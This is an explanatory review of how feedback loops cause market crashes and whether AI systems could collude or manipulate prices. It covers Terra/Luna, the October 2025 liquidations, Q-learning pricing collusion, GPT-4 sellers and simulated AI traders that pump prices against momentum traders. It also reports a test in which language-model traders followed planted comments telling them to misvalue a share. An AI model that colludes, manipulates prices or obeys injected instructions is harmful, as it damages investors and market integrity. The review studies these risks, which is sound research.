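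Issuing new Luna to redeem TerraUSD was tolerable only while Luna was valuable. At a price of $10, redeeming $1 billion of TerraUSD takes 100 million new Luna. At $1 it takes a billion, and at a tenth of a cent, a trillion. Luna owed much of its value to the demand for TerraUSD, so when people rushed out of TerraUSD, Luna fell as well. Once the total value of Luna fell below that of TerraUSD, the system could no longer pay holders a dollar for every coin, and each holder had a reason to get out before the others.

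In May 2022, large withdrawals and sales pushed TerraUSD below a dollar. Within about a week, the number of Luna coins rose from hundreds of millions to trillions. Luna became almost worthless, and TerraUSD never returned to a dollar, despite a Bitcoin reserve spent on defending its price. The damage spread, and *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) includes May 2022 among seven major cascades of forced selling in Bitcoin futures.

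In 1987 the sellers could run out of shares, but TerraUSD's rule created more of the token being sold each time its price dropped. The rule had no built-in limit on g.

### The crypto liquidations of 10 October 2025

Most leveraged trading in cryptocurrency uses perpetual futures, contracts that follow a coin's price and never expire. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) explains that a trader deposits margin instead of paying the full price, and that regular payments between buyers and sellers keep the contract's price close to the coin's. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) gives an example in which a fall of about 10% wipes out a $1,000 deposit, which implies a position of about $10,000. The exchange's program closes the position before the deposit runs out so that the exchange isn't left with the debt. It sells at any hour and at whatever price, without asking anyone.

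On 10 October 2025 the US government unexpectedly announced large tariffs on Chinese imports, and crypto prices collapsed. According to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026), which cites FTI Consulting, exchanges liquidated over $19 billion of leveraged positions within 24 hours, more than on any earlier day. Bitcoin fell to 18% below its record high.

The $19 billion total is uncertain. *Where does the criticality live?* notes that Binance, a large crypto exchange, no longer publishes detailed records of individual liquidations, so outsiders can't check the timing or size of its share. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) reports that the available trade records list each liquidation on both sides of the trade, so adding up both sides counts it twice. The $19 billion is also the size of the positions, not the traders' losses. At a leverage of ten,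 positions of that size would be backed by $1.9 billion in deposits.

Some traders who had bet correctly on a fall also lost their positions. Suppose one trader bets on a rise and another on a fall, each with a contract for ten coins at $100. The trader betting on a rise has deposited $100, which covers a fall to $90. If the price drops to $85 before the exchange can sell that position, the loss exceeds the deposit by $50. Exchanges usually have a reserve for this, but if it isn't enough, they close the winning position as well, which is called auto-deleveraging. In the simplest version they close it at $90, so the winner makes $100 instead of $150. Exchanges do this by a fixed rule because a crypto platform often has no practical way to recover the money from the loser later.

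Hyperliquid, an exchange whose rules and trades are public, auto-deleveraged about $2 billion of positions that day. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) traces the episode through a five-minute window starting at 21:16 UTC. An early wave of about $177 million mostly hit smaller coins, and a later one of about $387 million mainly hit Bitcoin, Ether and two other large coins.

Auto-deleveraging can weaken the loop, since closing two opposite positions against each other requires no buyer in the order book. It can also cause new sales. If it closes the futures position of a trader who sold futures to offset the risk of owning coins, the trader is left with only the coins in a falling market and may sell them.

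*Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* tried to measure the strength of the loop from a log of individual trades. It describes the loop as subcritical, meaning that each liquidation triggered fewer than one further liquidation on average. Such a loop dies out by itself, but an average of 0.8, for example, would still turn a 3% shock into a 15% fall. The log begins in May 2025, so October's is the only major cascade the study could measure this way. The count also leaves out market makers who withdraw and traders who sell in fear, so it captures only part of g.

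The study found another sign that the shock came from outside. A market close to running away should recover more slowly from small disturbances, just as the price in the linear model returns more slowly when its factor is close to 1. Recovery did not slow before the cascades of February and October 2025, both of which followed tariff news. But it did slow before the cascade of April 2025, which also followed tariff news, so the pattern is far from reliable.

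Simulations offer only weak support for the idea that less leverage would have prevented crashes. *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (Pham, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) reports 500 simulations of a Bitcoin futures market, of which 17.6% ended in a crash. The researchers' statistical model predicted that reducing leverage would cut the crash rate to 13.6%. But they calculated "leverage" from the speed and acceleration of the price rather than from traders' borrowing, and they limit their causal claims to the simulator.

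### Why simple rules are enough

None of these rules learned from experience. The strength of a loop depends on how much money follows the rule, how sharply the rule reacts and how many buyers are left. A clever program and a one-line formula have the same effect on the price if they sell the same amount at the same moment.

A fixed rule can be more dangerous than a self-adjusting one because it keeps reacting the same way after the market has changed. Portfolio insurance relied on its users being able to sell futures at close to the current price, which was possible for the first pension fund that used it but not for all of them at once. Simple rules are also easy to copy, so they can spread until their assumptions fail. And when a lender or an exchange enforces the rule, the owner of the position cannot decide that the price has fallen too far and refuse to sell.

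The advantage of rules that force selling is that outsiders can calculate the sales in advance if they know how much money follows the rules. Miller and colleagues wanted the market to have better and faster information about pending portfolio insurance orders. By the spring of 1988, portfolio insurance had declined substantially, and its sellers had changed their programs to give managers more freedom when futures traded far below share prices.

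## Can learning algorithms collude or manipulate prices by themselves?

People wrote the selling rules behind the crashes of 1987 and 2025, but a learning algorithm may arrive at a strategy that nobody asked for. In simulations, learning programs have kept prices high together without communicating, and have pushed up a price to sell to the traders who followed it. The best evidence from a real market is a study of German petrol stations, which found higher profit margins but could not observe the software that set the prices.

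### Two programs selling rival products

Tacit collusion means that competitors keep prices or profits above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. To test whether programs could learn it, Calvano and colleagues had two Q-learning programs play a pricing game. Each sold one product that cost, say, $1 to make, and the two products were similar but not identical. In every period, both programs chose one of 15 prices at the same time, based only on the two prices from the previous period. There were 225 possible pairs of previous prices, so each program had a table of 3,375 cells, one for each price it could choose after each pair. Customers bought one product, the other or neither, according to a fixed formula that the programs were not given.

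The formula provides two benchmarks. If each seller charges the price that is best for it given the other's, both charge about $1.47, and for every 100 potential customers each earns about $22.30. If they acted as one monopolist, both would charge about $1.92 and earn $33.75 each. The researchers measured where the programs ended up between these points:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

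A profit of $32 would be a gain of 85%. The team tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and the speed at which random experiments die out, running 1,000 sessions for each. The average gain was between 70% and 90% for every combination, and 85% for the one they examined most closely.

High prices alone do not prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to discover that a lower price would earn more. To test this, the researchers took pairs of programs that had settled, forced one to cut its price for a single period, and then let both carry on. Suppose both charge $1.78 and each earns about $32 per 100 customers. By the demand formula, a cut to $1.60 raises the cheater's profit to about $35.50 for that period. In the experiment, the other program responded by cutting its price by about 13%, to roughly $1.54. The cheater, free to choose again, charged about the same, which leaves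 each with around $25. In most cases prices returned to their old level after five to seven periods. More than 95% of such cuts were unprofitable, and on average they reduced the cheater's discounted profits by 3% to 4%.

After a small price cut, both programs went below the cut price before they climbed back. This is what punishment would look like, whereas a price drifting back to its resting point would not fall further first. The programs also priced almost competitively when the researchers removed their memory, without which punishment is impossible.

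The result survived many changes to the game, though some of them weakened it considerably.

| Version of the game | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two sellers, 15 prices | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| 100 prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| One seller's cost a quarter of the other's | 71% |
| A seller enters and leaves at random | under 60% |
| Programs that care little about later profits (discount factor 0.35) | 16% |

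Up to 12% can arise just because the competitive price is not on the list and the programs use the next one up, so the last row is close to competition. The results for three and four sellers are more surprising, because in early laboratory experiments with people, tacit collusion was common between two sellers, rare among three and almost unknown among four or more. Some later experiments found that larger groups could also collude tacitly.

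### German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened to the stations' margins, the difference between the pump price and the wholesale cost. Stations must report their price changes to a public database, but it doesn't show which ones bought the software. The researchers therefore looked for stations that abruptly began changing prices more often or responding faster to rivals, and treated the date of that shift as the date of adoption.

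Margins rose by about 9% on average at fuel stations that adopted pricing algorithms and had a competitor nearby, but not at adopters without one. In areas with exactly two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted, but rose by 28% when both did. The increase took about a year to appear.

This pattern is hard to explain by better forecasting alone, because a forecast of demand should also help a station with no competitor. It is consistent with programs slowly learning not to undercut each other. But stations that expected higher margins may have been more likely to buy the software. To address this, the researchers used the adoption decisions of each brand's head office, which depend less on conditions at any one station. They could not inspect the programs or force a price cut, so they could not run an equivalent of the punishment test. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous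 exploration* (2023) rightly counts the study as evidence of algorithmic collusion, but the evidence is about outcomes, not how the software reached them.

The timing also casts doubt on learned collusion as the explanation. According to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), the German stations changed prices about once an hour on average. At that rate, a year has about 8,760 steps, but the Q-learning programs in the pricing game needed several hundred thousand. Either the petrol software learned much more efficiently, or something other than learned collusion raised the margins. For example, two stations that bought the same supplier's program might have ended up with similar cautious prices without learning anything from each other.

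### Language models as sellers

A language model starts with a great deal of information about pricing and competition from its training text, rather than with an empty table. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices in a market similar to the one in the pricing game above. In each period, the model received its instructions, recent prices and sales, and its own earlier notes, then set a price and wrote new notes.

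A single model without competitors learned to charge close to the monopoly price. Two competing models soon charged more than the competitive price, in runs of only 300 periods, which would take less than two weeks at one price change an hour.

Small differences in the instructions changed the prices. Both versions told the model to pursue long-run profit, and one also reminded it that undercutting a competitor usually brings more sales. Prices were lower with the reminder but still above the competitive level. A firm could therefore end up with less competitive pricing because of a phrase that nobody thought important. The models' notes included concerns about price wars, and the researchers concluded that these concerns contributed to the high prices. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the exact prices are a poor guide to what current models would charge.

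### Speculators who hold back

In financial markets the programs that might collude are often traders with an information advantage, and what they would suppress is their own trading. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, built a simulated market to see whether they would. In each period a new asset trades and then expires at its true value, much like an option on its last day. Several speculators know the true value in advance. Noise traders buy and sell at random, for reasons unrelated to value. Another group ignores the news and simply buys when the price is below the asset's usual value and sells when it is above. A market maker sees the combined orders of speculators and noise traders and sets the price so as to minimise:

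(its own holding)² + θ × (price − true value)²

The weight θ sets how much the market maker cares about an accurate price compared with a small holding.

An invented example shows why speculators would gain by trading less. An asset usually worth $100 will turn out to be worth $112. Two speculators know this, and every 1,000 units they buy raises the price by $1.

| Units bought by A and B | Price | Profit of A | Profit of B |
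|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 each (competition) | $108.00 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| 3,000 each (cartel) | $106.00 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| 4,500 and 3,000 (A cheats) | $107.50 | $20,250 | $13,500 |

As in the pricing game, each speculator does better by cheating for one period, so restraint lasts only if something discourages cheating. The speculators can see the price but not each other's orders. If noise traders usually move the price by 20 cents, B can infer from a price of $107.50 that A cheated, and can respond by trading aggressively from then on. If noise traders usually move it by $5, B cannot tell whether they or A caused that price.

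The researchers proved that a threat of this kind can work only if noise is low and there are enough traders who ignore news. Without those traders, the market maker focuses on estimating the true value from the orders. Speculators then have to trade cautiously anyway to avoid revealing what they know, and the price carries too little information to show that someone has cheated.

### Collusion at low and at high noise

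Dou and his co-authors then replaced the speculators with independent Q-learning programs. Each program received the previous period's price and the true value in both the previous and current periods, chose how much to trade, and learned from its own profit.

When noise was low, the programs first learned to trade aggressively, which is profitable against opponents still acting at random. As random experiments became rarer, the programs met each other's aggressive orders and their profits fell. They then learned through occasional experiments that restraint earned more after a moderate price, when the others were also holding back. This shared restraint produced another moderate price, so the pattern repeated. After a price that had moved strongly with the news, trading aggressively was still the best choice, and all the programs did so. The result works like a threat of punishment, although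 no program had a model of its opponents.

At high noise, the programs cannot detect cheating from the price, yet profits were again above the competitive level, this time because the programs learned badly. Suppose that aggressive trading earns $10 on average and cautious trading $9, and that the program's estimates are correct. Noise traders then push the price the wrong way, and one aggressive trade loses $10. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for aggressive trading falls to 0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $10 = $8. Because this is below $9, the program switches to cautious trading and rarely tries aggressive trading again, so the wrong estimate stays in the table. Had the noise produced a profit of $30 instead, the estimate would have risen to $12, and the program would have continued to trade aggressively until further results brought the estimate back to $10. Bad luck therefore has a more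 lasting effect than good luck, especially on the estimates for aggressive trades, which are more exposed to noise.

In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein says that profits were collusive when noise was low or high, but not when it was moderate. The researchers call the low-noise case "artificial intelligence" and the high-noise case "artificial stupidity". Moderate noise is presumably enough to hide cheating but not enough to distort learning much.

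Fewer speculators means more collusion in both cases. Programs that give more weight to later profits collude more when noise is low, but this weight makes little difference when noise is high, where no threat is involved. The two cases therefore differ as one would expect if they have different causes. The harm to the market is similar in both. In the invented example, a cartel leaves the price $6 from the true value, while competition leaves it $4 away. Dou and colleagues found that stronger collusion went together with less informative prices, larger mispricing and lower liquidity.

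### Pumping a price and selling to the followers

The programs described so far react to the last period. The same three economists later studied programs with a planning module, which estimates how today's trade will change tomorrow's market. Dou (2026) summarised the work in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*. The simulated market now contains momentum traders, who buy because a price has risen and sell because it has fallen, and arbitrageurs, who bet against a wrong price but have limited means to do so.

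Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an asset's true value rises from $100 to $104. Under the learned strategy, the speculators might all buy heavily and push the price to $106. Momentum traders see the rise and buy too, taking the price to $110. The speculators then sell, and the price returns to $104. They profit at the momentum traders' expense. The same thing can happen in reverse after bad news. Slides by Goldstein (2026) describe the end of the pattern as a "crash-like reversal".

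Coordinating on this is harder than holding back. When the price stands at $110, every speculator knows that it will fall to $104 and wants to sell before the others, which makes it difficult to keep to a joint plan to sell gradually. Punishment is also weak, because if someone sells early and the price never rises far, the others have no large profit to withhold. The programs nonetheless overcame both obstacles without communicating, by using several price thresholds in combination. The destabilising strategies emerged when momentum trading was strong. In the terms of the previous section, momentum traders are a loop with a large g, and the speculators learned to supply the first shock.

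### A program alone with a price formula

Manipulation does not require several programs. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, put a single learning program into a simulated market where every trade has a lasting effect on the price. The effect grows much more slowly than the trade:

lasting price change = θ × (order size)^0.1

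In the model, an order's effect on the price grows with its size to the power of 0.1, so an order twice as large moves the price by only 7% more. Someone who buys in 20 equal orders and then sells everything at once pushes the price up about 15 times as far as the sale pushes it down, because 20 / 20^0.1 is about 15. The model also includes a cost that rises with the square of each order's size, which limits how large a profitable scheme can be.

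The program was a neural network whose only inputs were the time, its own holding and the price. It trained for 500 rounds of 21 steps and had to finish each round holding nothing. It learned to buy in the first 20 steps and sell everything in the last. The researchers compared it with a conventional method that was given the correct formula but had to estimate its constants from a sample of simulated orders. They tested both on 1,000 new rounds at three levels of volatility, the size of the random price moves.

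- At the highest level, which the researchers derived from Microsoft's share price in April 2018, no method made a statistically significant profit.
- At between a fifth and a sixth of that level, the program made a small but significant profit. The conventional method lost money with a sample of 500 orders and roughly broke even with 5,000.
- At about an eighth, the conventional method with 5,000 orders earned more than the program.

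Manipulation was possible at all three levels, but random moves overwhelmed the opportunity at the only level taken from a real share. This is somewhat reassuring, though 1,000 test rounds are too few to detect a small average profit in a very noisy market.

The program's steady buying partly reflects how the researchers wrote its reward, which also qualifies the claim that it discovered manipulation. The reward at each step was the price times the amount bought, minus a cost. Tsaknaki and colleagues show that the trade that maximises this reward is always a purchase, and that with the opposite sign the program learns to sell first. This is true even if trades leave the price unchanged. The similar lesson they draw for firms is that a program that maximises a stated reward does not distinguish legitimate profits from profits that damage the market. They also cite Mizuta (2020), in which a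 program that evolved its strategy by trial and selection learned to pump up a price and then sell, in an artificial market with trend followers.

### Training time and unlike rivals

The most practical objection to the pricing experiments is that the programs took a long time to settle on a strategy. At the midpoint of the settings tried by Calvano and colleagues, sessions settled after 850,000 periods on average, and with more experimentation they took several million. A session counted as settled once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. A run of 850,000 periods lasts 97 years if prices change every hour, eight years if they change every five minutes, and ten days if they change every second.

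Profits began to rise well before the programs settled, but most of the gain came late. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* explains part of the delay. While a rival's prices are random, a program gains nothing by keeping its own price high, because the rival will neither reward nor punish it. Collusion can therefore develop only once the random experiments have largely stopped. The same paper reports that more advanced algorithms can learn collusive prices much faster, but only in some runs. The review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) describes a similar result from Hettich, whose program combined Q-learning with a neural network and colluded sooner than plain Q-learning, but with slightly lower final profits.

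Training programs in a simulated market first could shorten the time they need to learn to collude. To test this, Calvano's group paired programs whose strategies had settled with new partners. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, which shows that each original pair had learned a form of cooperation that worked only between them. The gain then recovered in less than a tenth of the original time, although not fully. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes another experiment in which collusion broke down when programs moved from the training environment to a different market. Training in advance helps less than it does in chess, where the rules stay the same whoever the opponent is.

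Competing firms also rarely use identical software. When Hettich's faster program played against the ordinary Q-learner, it exploited the slower program instead of colluding with it. Similarly, margins in the petrol study rose only where both stations had adopted pricing algorithms. The pricing experiments, and apparently the trading ones, used programs of a single type that learned side by side, which is probably the easiest case for collusion. The 2025 review also finds little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices.

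Having only a few permitted prices could also make it easier for programs to coordinate, but the pricing experiment gives only modest support to this objection. With 100 prices instead of 15, the gain was 70%, even though the programs had larger tables and no extra time to fill them. Adding only lower prices to the list reduced the gain, but it stayed above 60%.

### Strategy or bad learning

In the high-noise trading market, high profits came from a mistake, and the same may be true of some pricing experiments. Waltman and Kaymak (2008) had programs choose how much to produce. Even programs with no memory and no interest in later profits produced less than they would under competition, which raised prices, although without memory they could not punish rivals. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* reports that Asker and co-authors traced high prices among memoryless programs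 to the way Q-learning updates its table. It changes one cell at a time, so a price that did badly once can keep its poor score long after conditions have changed. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* cites work showing that collusion disappears if Q-learning programs experiment enough.

High profits that rest on shared errors should be less durable than profits that rest on a threat. A firm might notice that its program is earning less than it could and replace it, or a smarter rival could exploit the program's mistakes. In the invented trading example, a speculator that traded aggressively against a cautious one would earn $20,250 to the other's $13,500.

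For the two-seller pricing game, the objection is weak. In the combination the researchers studied most closely, each program was playing its best response to the other in about half the sessions, and when it was not, it lost only a fraction of 1%. The punishments are further evidence against the objection. For high-noise trading, the objection is right about the cause, and Dou and colleagues accept that this case may not count as collusion under the stricter definition used in the pricing study. They reply that the bias arises just as robustly and has largely the same effects on prices and liquidity. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) suggests reserving the term "collusion" for cases where the conduct of several firms jointly sustains the high prices that algorithms set.

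Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", which he argues means a secret agreement. Dou and his co-authors say from the start that there was no agreement, communication or intent. Economists have long called this "tacit collusion", so the dispute is mostly about vocabulary, though the word implies an accusation that is unfair when the cause is a programming error. The distinction also matters in court because competition law mainly targets agreements.

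### From simulation to real markets

Goldstein argues that experiments on programs avoid the usual worry about external validity, that behaviour in the laboratory may not carry over to the outside world. People may act differently when researchers are watching, but a program cannot distinguish a simulated market from a real one. He concludes that the results are "quite credible" as a guide to AI's effects on real financial markets.

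Given the same table and the same situation, a Q-learning program does the same thing wherever it runs. But external validity also depends on whether the simulated market resembles the real one, and the experimental results changed substantially with market conditions. In the pricing game, pairing a program with a new partner that ran the same code cut the profit gain from 85% to 20%. In the trading simulation, the programs colluded at low noise, competed at moderate noise and earned collusive profits by mistake at high noise. Predicting which outcome applies to a given share requires knowing how noisy its market is, who else trades in it and how they learn. In the single-trader study, a profitable manipulation became undetectable at a realistic level of volatility. It is doubtful that language models behave consistently even in the same situation, because a small change of wording in their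 instructions changed the prices they set.

Goldstein himself acknowledges that researchers have no data showing which traders use which algorithms, so they can't check whether the programs in the simulations resemble the ones in use. Dou and colleagues note that learning programs have reached real markets, for example in an SEC-approved order type at Nasdaq, but using such a program is not evidence of collusion.

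The evidence from real markets is therefore limited to the petrol study and others like it, which found that margins rose where competing sellers had apparently both adopted pricing software. The punishments after a price cut, the collusion among speculators and the pumping of prices against momentum traders have so far appeared only in simulations. A faster market would remove one obstacle to such learning, since a million trading periods can pass in days or hours. The learning could thus happen soonest in finance, where outsiders also have the least chance of seeing it.

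## Do similar AI models make investors move together?

Investors can move together without learning a joint strategy. If thousands of them rely on a few AI models trained on much the same data, the models may respond to a piece of news in the same way and place the same order within minutes. In *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Bank of England warned that more advanced AI trading could lead firms to take increasingly correlated positions and act alike during market stress, which would amplify shocks.

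So far the evidence comes almost entirely from simulations. Similar models often act alike in these simulations, but the effect on the market ranges from more accurate prices to crashes.

### When moving together does harm

Suppose a share is worth $100 and the company loses a contract, which lowers its value to $90. A thousand investors read the news and sell, and the price falls to $90. This is herding, because many investors make the same trade at the same time, but it is also how prices adjust to news.

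The same trade does harm if the news was false, because the price then moves away from the true value and nobody in the crowd disagrees. Even if the news was true, the trade can do harm when all the orders arrive within a minute, because there may be too few buyers and the price may drop to $80 before it recovers to $90. Funds and banks face a further danger, because withdrawals by some customers can make it sensible for the others to withdraw too.

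A high correlation between traders is therefore not enough to show that they are dangerous. The danger also depends on whether their shared interpretation is right, how quickly they act on it, and how much selling the market can absorb.

### A run on a simulated fund

A mutual fund pools investors' money and lets them redeem their shares, meaning that they hand them back for cash. If the fund has to sell assets cheaply to pay them, the investors who stay bear the loss. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper published by the European Central Bank (ECB), put AI investors in this position. Their fund has 50 investors with one share each, and 30 of them can choose to redeem. Whoever redeems gets $1 now, but the fund must sell $1.25 of assets to pay it. Each investor who stays receives:

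payoff for staying = 2 × s × (50 − 1.25 × W) / (50 − W)

The strength of the economy, s, ranges from 0 to 1. If nobody else redeems, staying pays 2s dollars, which beats the $1 from redeeming when s is above 0.5. If all 29 other active investors redeem, staying pays only about 1.31s dollars, which beats $1 when s is above about 0.76. Between these values, the better choice depends on how many others redeem. At s = 0.6, staying pays $1.20 if everyone else stays and 79 cents if everyone else redeems, and it pays the same as redeeming when exactly 20 others redeem.

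The economists compared two kinds of investor. One was a Q-learning program that learned the payoffs from scratch over 500,000 rounds. The other was R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which received the payoff formula in its instructions and decided once, without practice. Each of the 30 active investors was a separate call to the same model with the same instructions.

In a second version of the game, the fund pays $2 per share with probability s and nothing otherwise, before any loss from redemptions. The average payoff is the same as before, so investors who care only about the average should not change their behaviour.

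| Strength of the economy | Theory, both versions | Q-learning, no default | Q-learning, default possible | Language model, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | All redeem | All redeem | All redeem | All redeem |
| 0.5 to 0.76 | All redeem or all stay | All redeem below 0.56, all stay above | All redeem | Some redeem, fewer as s rises |
| 0.76 to about 0.85 | All stay | All stay | Most or all redeem | All stay |

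At s = 0.85 the Q-learning programs took a certain $1, although they would have earned an average of $1.70 if everyone had stayed. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned once by a hot stove will then avoid cold stoves too. This behavior resembles the bad learning in the previous section's noisy trading market.

Suppose that s is 0.8 and that a program has correctly learned that staying is worth $1.60. With the study's learning rate of 0.1, each default cuts the estimate by a tenth, so five defaults in a row take it to $1.44, $1.30, $1.17, $1.05 and $0.94. Staying now looks worse than the certain $1. The chance of five defaults in a row is only 1 in 3,125, but such a run is almost bound to happen over so many rounds. The program then redeems and, as in the trading market, rarely corrects its estimate.

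The programs make this mistake together partly because the fund fails for everyone at once, so all those that stayed record a zero in the same round. When some leave, staying also becomes less profitable for the rest. The programs have this bad experience in common, but they share no model or news. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a later summary for the ECB by the same economists, contrasts this outcome, which was bad for all the programs, with the pricing experiments, in which programs settled on a result that was good for all of them.

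The effect is smaller when a default is less severe. In another test, the fund still paid 75 cents after a default and paid less in good times to keep the average the same. The point at which the programs stopped redeeming fell by about 0.2, to below 0.76. Real mutual funds rarely lose everything, and certainly not one time in five, so the run in the main experiment is an extreme case. Slower learning only delayed the run. Letting the fund run out of cash made it worse, and the programs then kept redeeming up to about 0.95.

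### Thirty copies of one model that disagree

The language model had the opposite weakness. It ignored default risk, as theory recommends, and correctly identified how many redemptions would make staying unprofitable. But between 0.5 and 0.76, the 30 copies disagreed on what to do. Anand and colleagues used another language model to sort the copies' written reasoning. Some copies assumed the others would choose the best outcome for the group, and stayed. Others assumed everyone would play it safe, treated the others' choices as coin flips, or prepared for the worst, and these all redeemed.

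The model ran at its least random setting, so tiny numerical differences between calls must have led the copies to different answers. That is plausible when a question has two equally defensible answers. Copies of one model with the same instructions therefore won't necessarily make the same trade.

Giving each copy slightly different information made their reasoning more alike. Each investor received a private estimate of s, off by up to 0.05 in either direction, instead of its exact value. All 30 copies reasoned that everyone would redeem below some cutoff, and each applied that rule to its own estimate. At s = 0.55, 14 stayed and 16 redeemed, only because their estimates differed. An outsider could predict this split, unlike the earlier disagreement.

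The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the language model was told the rules and the Q-learning programs had to discover them. The economists also tried replacing the formula with a story about a fund, and the results barely changed. A version that did not mention funds at all led to fewer redemptions. They suspect that mentioning money makes the model more cautious, a side effect of training it on human feedback. They tested one language model, and it was never shown the results of its choices. They did not test a mixture of learning programs and language models, which is probably closer to what a real fund would face.

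### Do better models act more alike?

In a market, unlike in the fund game, an investor who disagrees can take the other side of the trade. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured how often different language models fail to disagree. They split each order into a part that responds to the gap between price and value and a remainder that responds to everything else, such as recent price trends or the tone of the news. If N traders have remainders with variance v and an average correlation of r, then:

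variance of the average remainder = (1 − r) × v / N + r × v

The first term shrinks as traders are added, because independent quirks cancel out, but the second term stays the same. In their data v was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, so r was a little under 0.5. With r at that level, even an unlimited number of models would be no better than about two independent ones.

These figures come from giving seven models from several companies the same 64 trading situations. More capable models had more similar remainders. Scores on general tests unrelated to finance accounted for roughly half of the variation in similarity between pairs of models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. If this holds more widely, a regulator could not solve the problem by making sure investors buy their AI from different suppliers.

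The link may be weaker than it appears. The remainder is not an error, and two good models that both sensibly take account of analysts' views will have similar remainders, while a weak model that answers erratically will not resemble any other model. Part of the correlation may therefore arise just because better models are more consistent. The 21 pairs also come from only seven models, so they are not 21 independent pieces of evidence.

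Ross and colleagues then let language models trade in a simulated market for a single share. Its true value jumped from $100 to $120 after a third of the 100 rounds and fell to $90 after two thirds. The other traders bought and sold at random. Each time language models replaced more of these traders, the price followed the true value more closely, for all three models tested. When language models made up the whole market, the remaining gap between price and value was about $1.33 with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with its Claude Sonnet 4.6. The less capable models left smaller gaps because they had a higher gain, meaning they traded more shares for each dollar of mispricing (about 1.5 for Gemini and 1.15 for Sonnet). Similar behaviour was useful here because each model received a roughly correct estimate of the share's value. The researchers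 also report that AI traders amplified instability at its peak, so the improvement applies to the average.

In the last experiment, every trader also read eight comments in every round. When the comments were a mixture of ordinary market remarks, the models still traded in the right direction every time. In the other version, all eight comments claimed that the estimate was 25–30% too high and told the traders to use a lower one. If the value has just risen to $120 and the price is still $100, a trader who believes the comments thinks the share is worth between $92 and $96, and sells when it should buy. Only 42% of Sonnet's orders in this version moved the price towards the share's true value, compared with 54% for Haiku and 68% for Gemini. With language models as the only traders, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders.

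This experiment is close to a worst case. Real commentary is rarely unanimous, and the comments included an instruction, so the experiment partly measures whether the models follow instructions. It does show that adding AI traders makes a market better or worse depending on whether the information they share is correct.

### How many similar agents turn a sell-off into a crash?

Shared information can cause trouble even when it is true. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, simulated an ordinary sell-off and counted how many similar agents it took to turn it into a crash. They first recorded how three language models handled a position of 300 shares in different conditions. Without news, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna never traded. DeepSeek V4 Flash sold in 89% of cases when the price had fallen 6% in five minutes and the position was losing money. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash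 often bought after a fall, but sometimes sold if the position was losing money. Hundreds of simulated agents then traded with these probabilities for an hour.

The simulated share is worth $100 throughout. Value traders buy 80 shares a second for each dollar by which the price is below $100, so a steady stream of selling pushes the price down until they buy as much as others sell:

fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second / 80

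A fund that sells 120,000 shares in ten minutes sells 200 a second, which should lower the price by about $2.50. In the simulation, the price fell by 2.6%. A fund that sells 220,000 shares in five minutes should lower the price by about $9.20, and the simulated fall was 9.2%, similar to the crash of 2010. Each agent makes a decision every four minutes and sells its whole position in one order. If 300 agents all sold within the same four minutes, they would add sales of 375 shares a second and lower the price by nearly another $4.70.

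The smaller sale led to a price fall of at least 5% in 32% of runs with 200 DeepSeek agents and in 94% with 300. It took many more Gemini agents to produce similar results. Such a fall occurred in 58% of runs with 600 Gemini agents and in 92% with 800. Luna agents made no difference because they did not react to prices. The larger sale lowered the price by 9.2% on its own, by 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents and by 23.7% with 800.

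The next table shows how far the price fell on average when Wang and Saxena changed one condition at a time. The agents follow DeepSeek's behaviour unless otherwise noted.

| Condition | Smaller sale, no agents | Smaller sale, 400 agents | Larger sale, no agents | Larger sale, 400 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 2.6% | 6.6% | 9.2% | 17.3% |
| Half as many value traders | 5.1% | 18.0% | 18.4% | 31.6% |
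| Twice as many value traders | 1.3% | 2.2% | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| Agents decide every minute | 2.6% | 24.2% | 9.2% | 35.9% |
| Each agent has its own rhythm, 1 to 10 minutes | 2.6% | 5.4% | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| Three models mixed | 2.6% | 4.9% | 9.2% | 12.8% |
| Five investor types instead of one | 2.6% | 7.9% | 9.2% | 14.1% |

A deeper market reduces the agents' effect more than proportionally. With twice as many value traders, the fall was smaller and the 400 agents added 0.9 percentage points to it instead of 4, because a smaller fall also gives fewer agents a reason to sell. Faster agents deepened the fall because more of their sales arrived before the value traders could absorb the earlier ones. Giving each agent its own rhythm reduced the fall by spreading out the orders.

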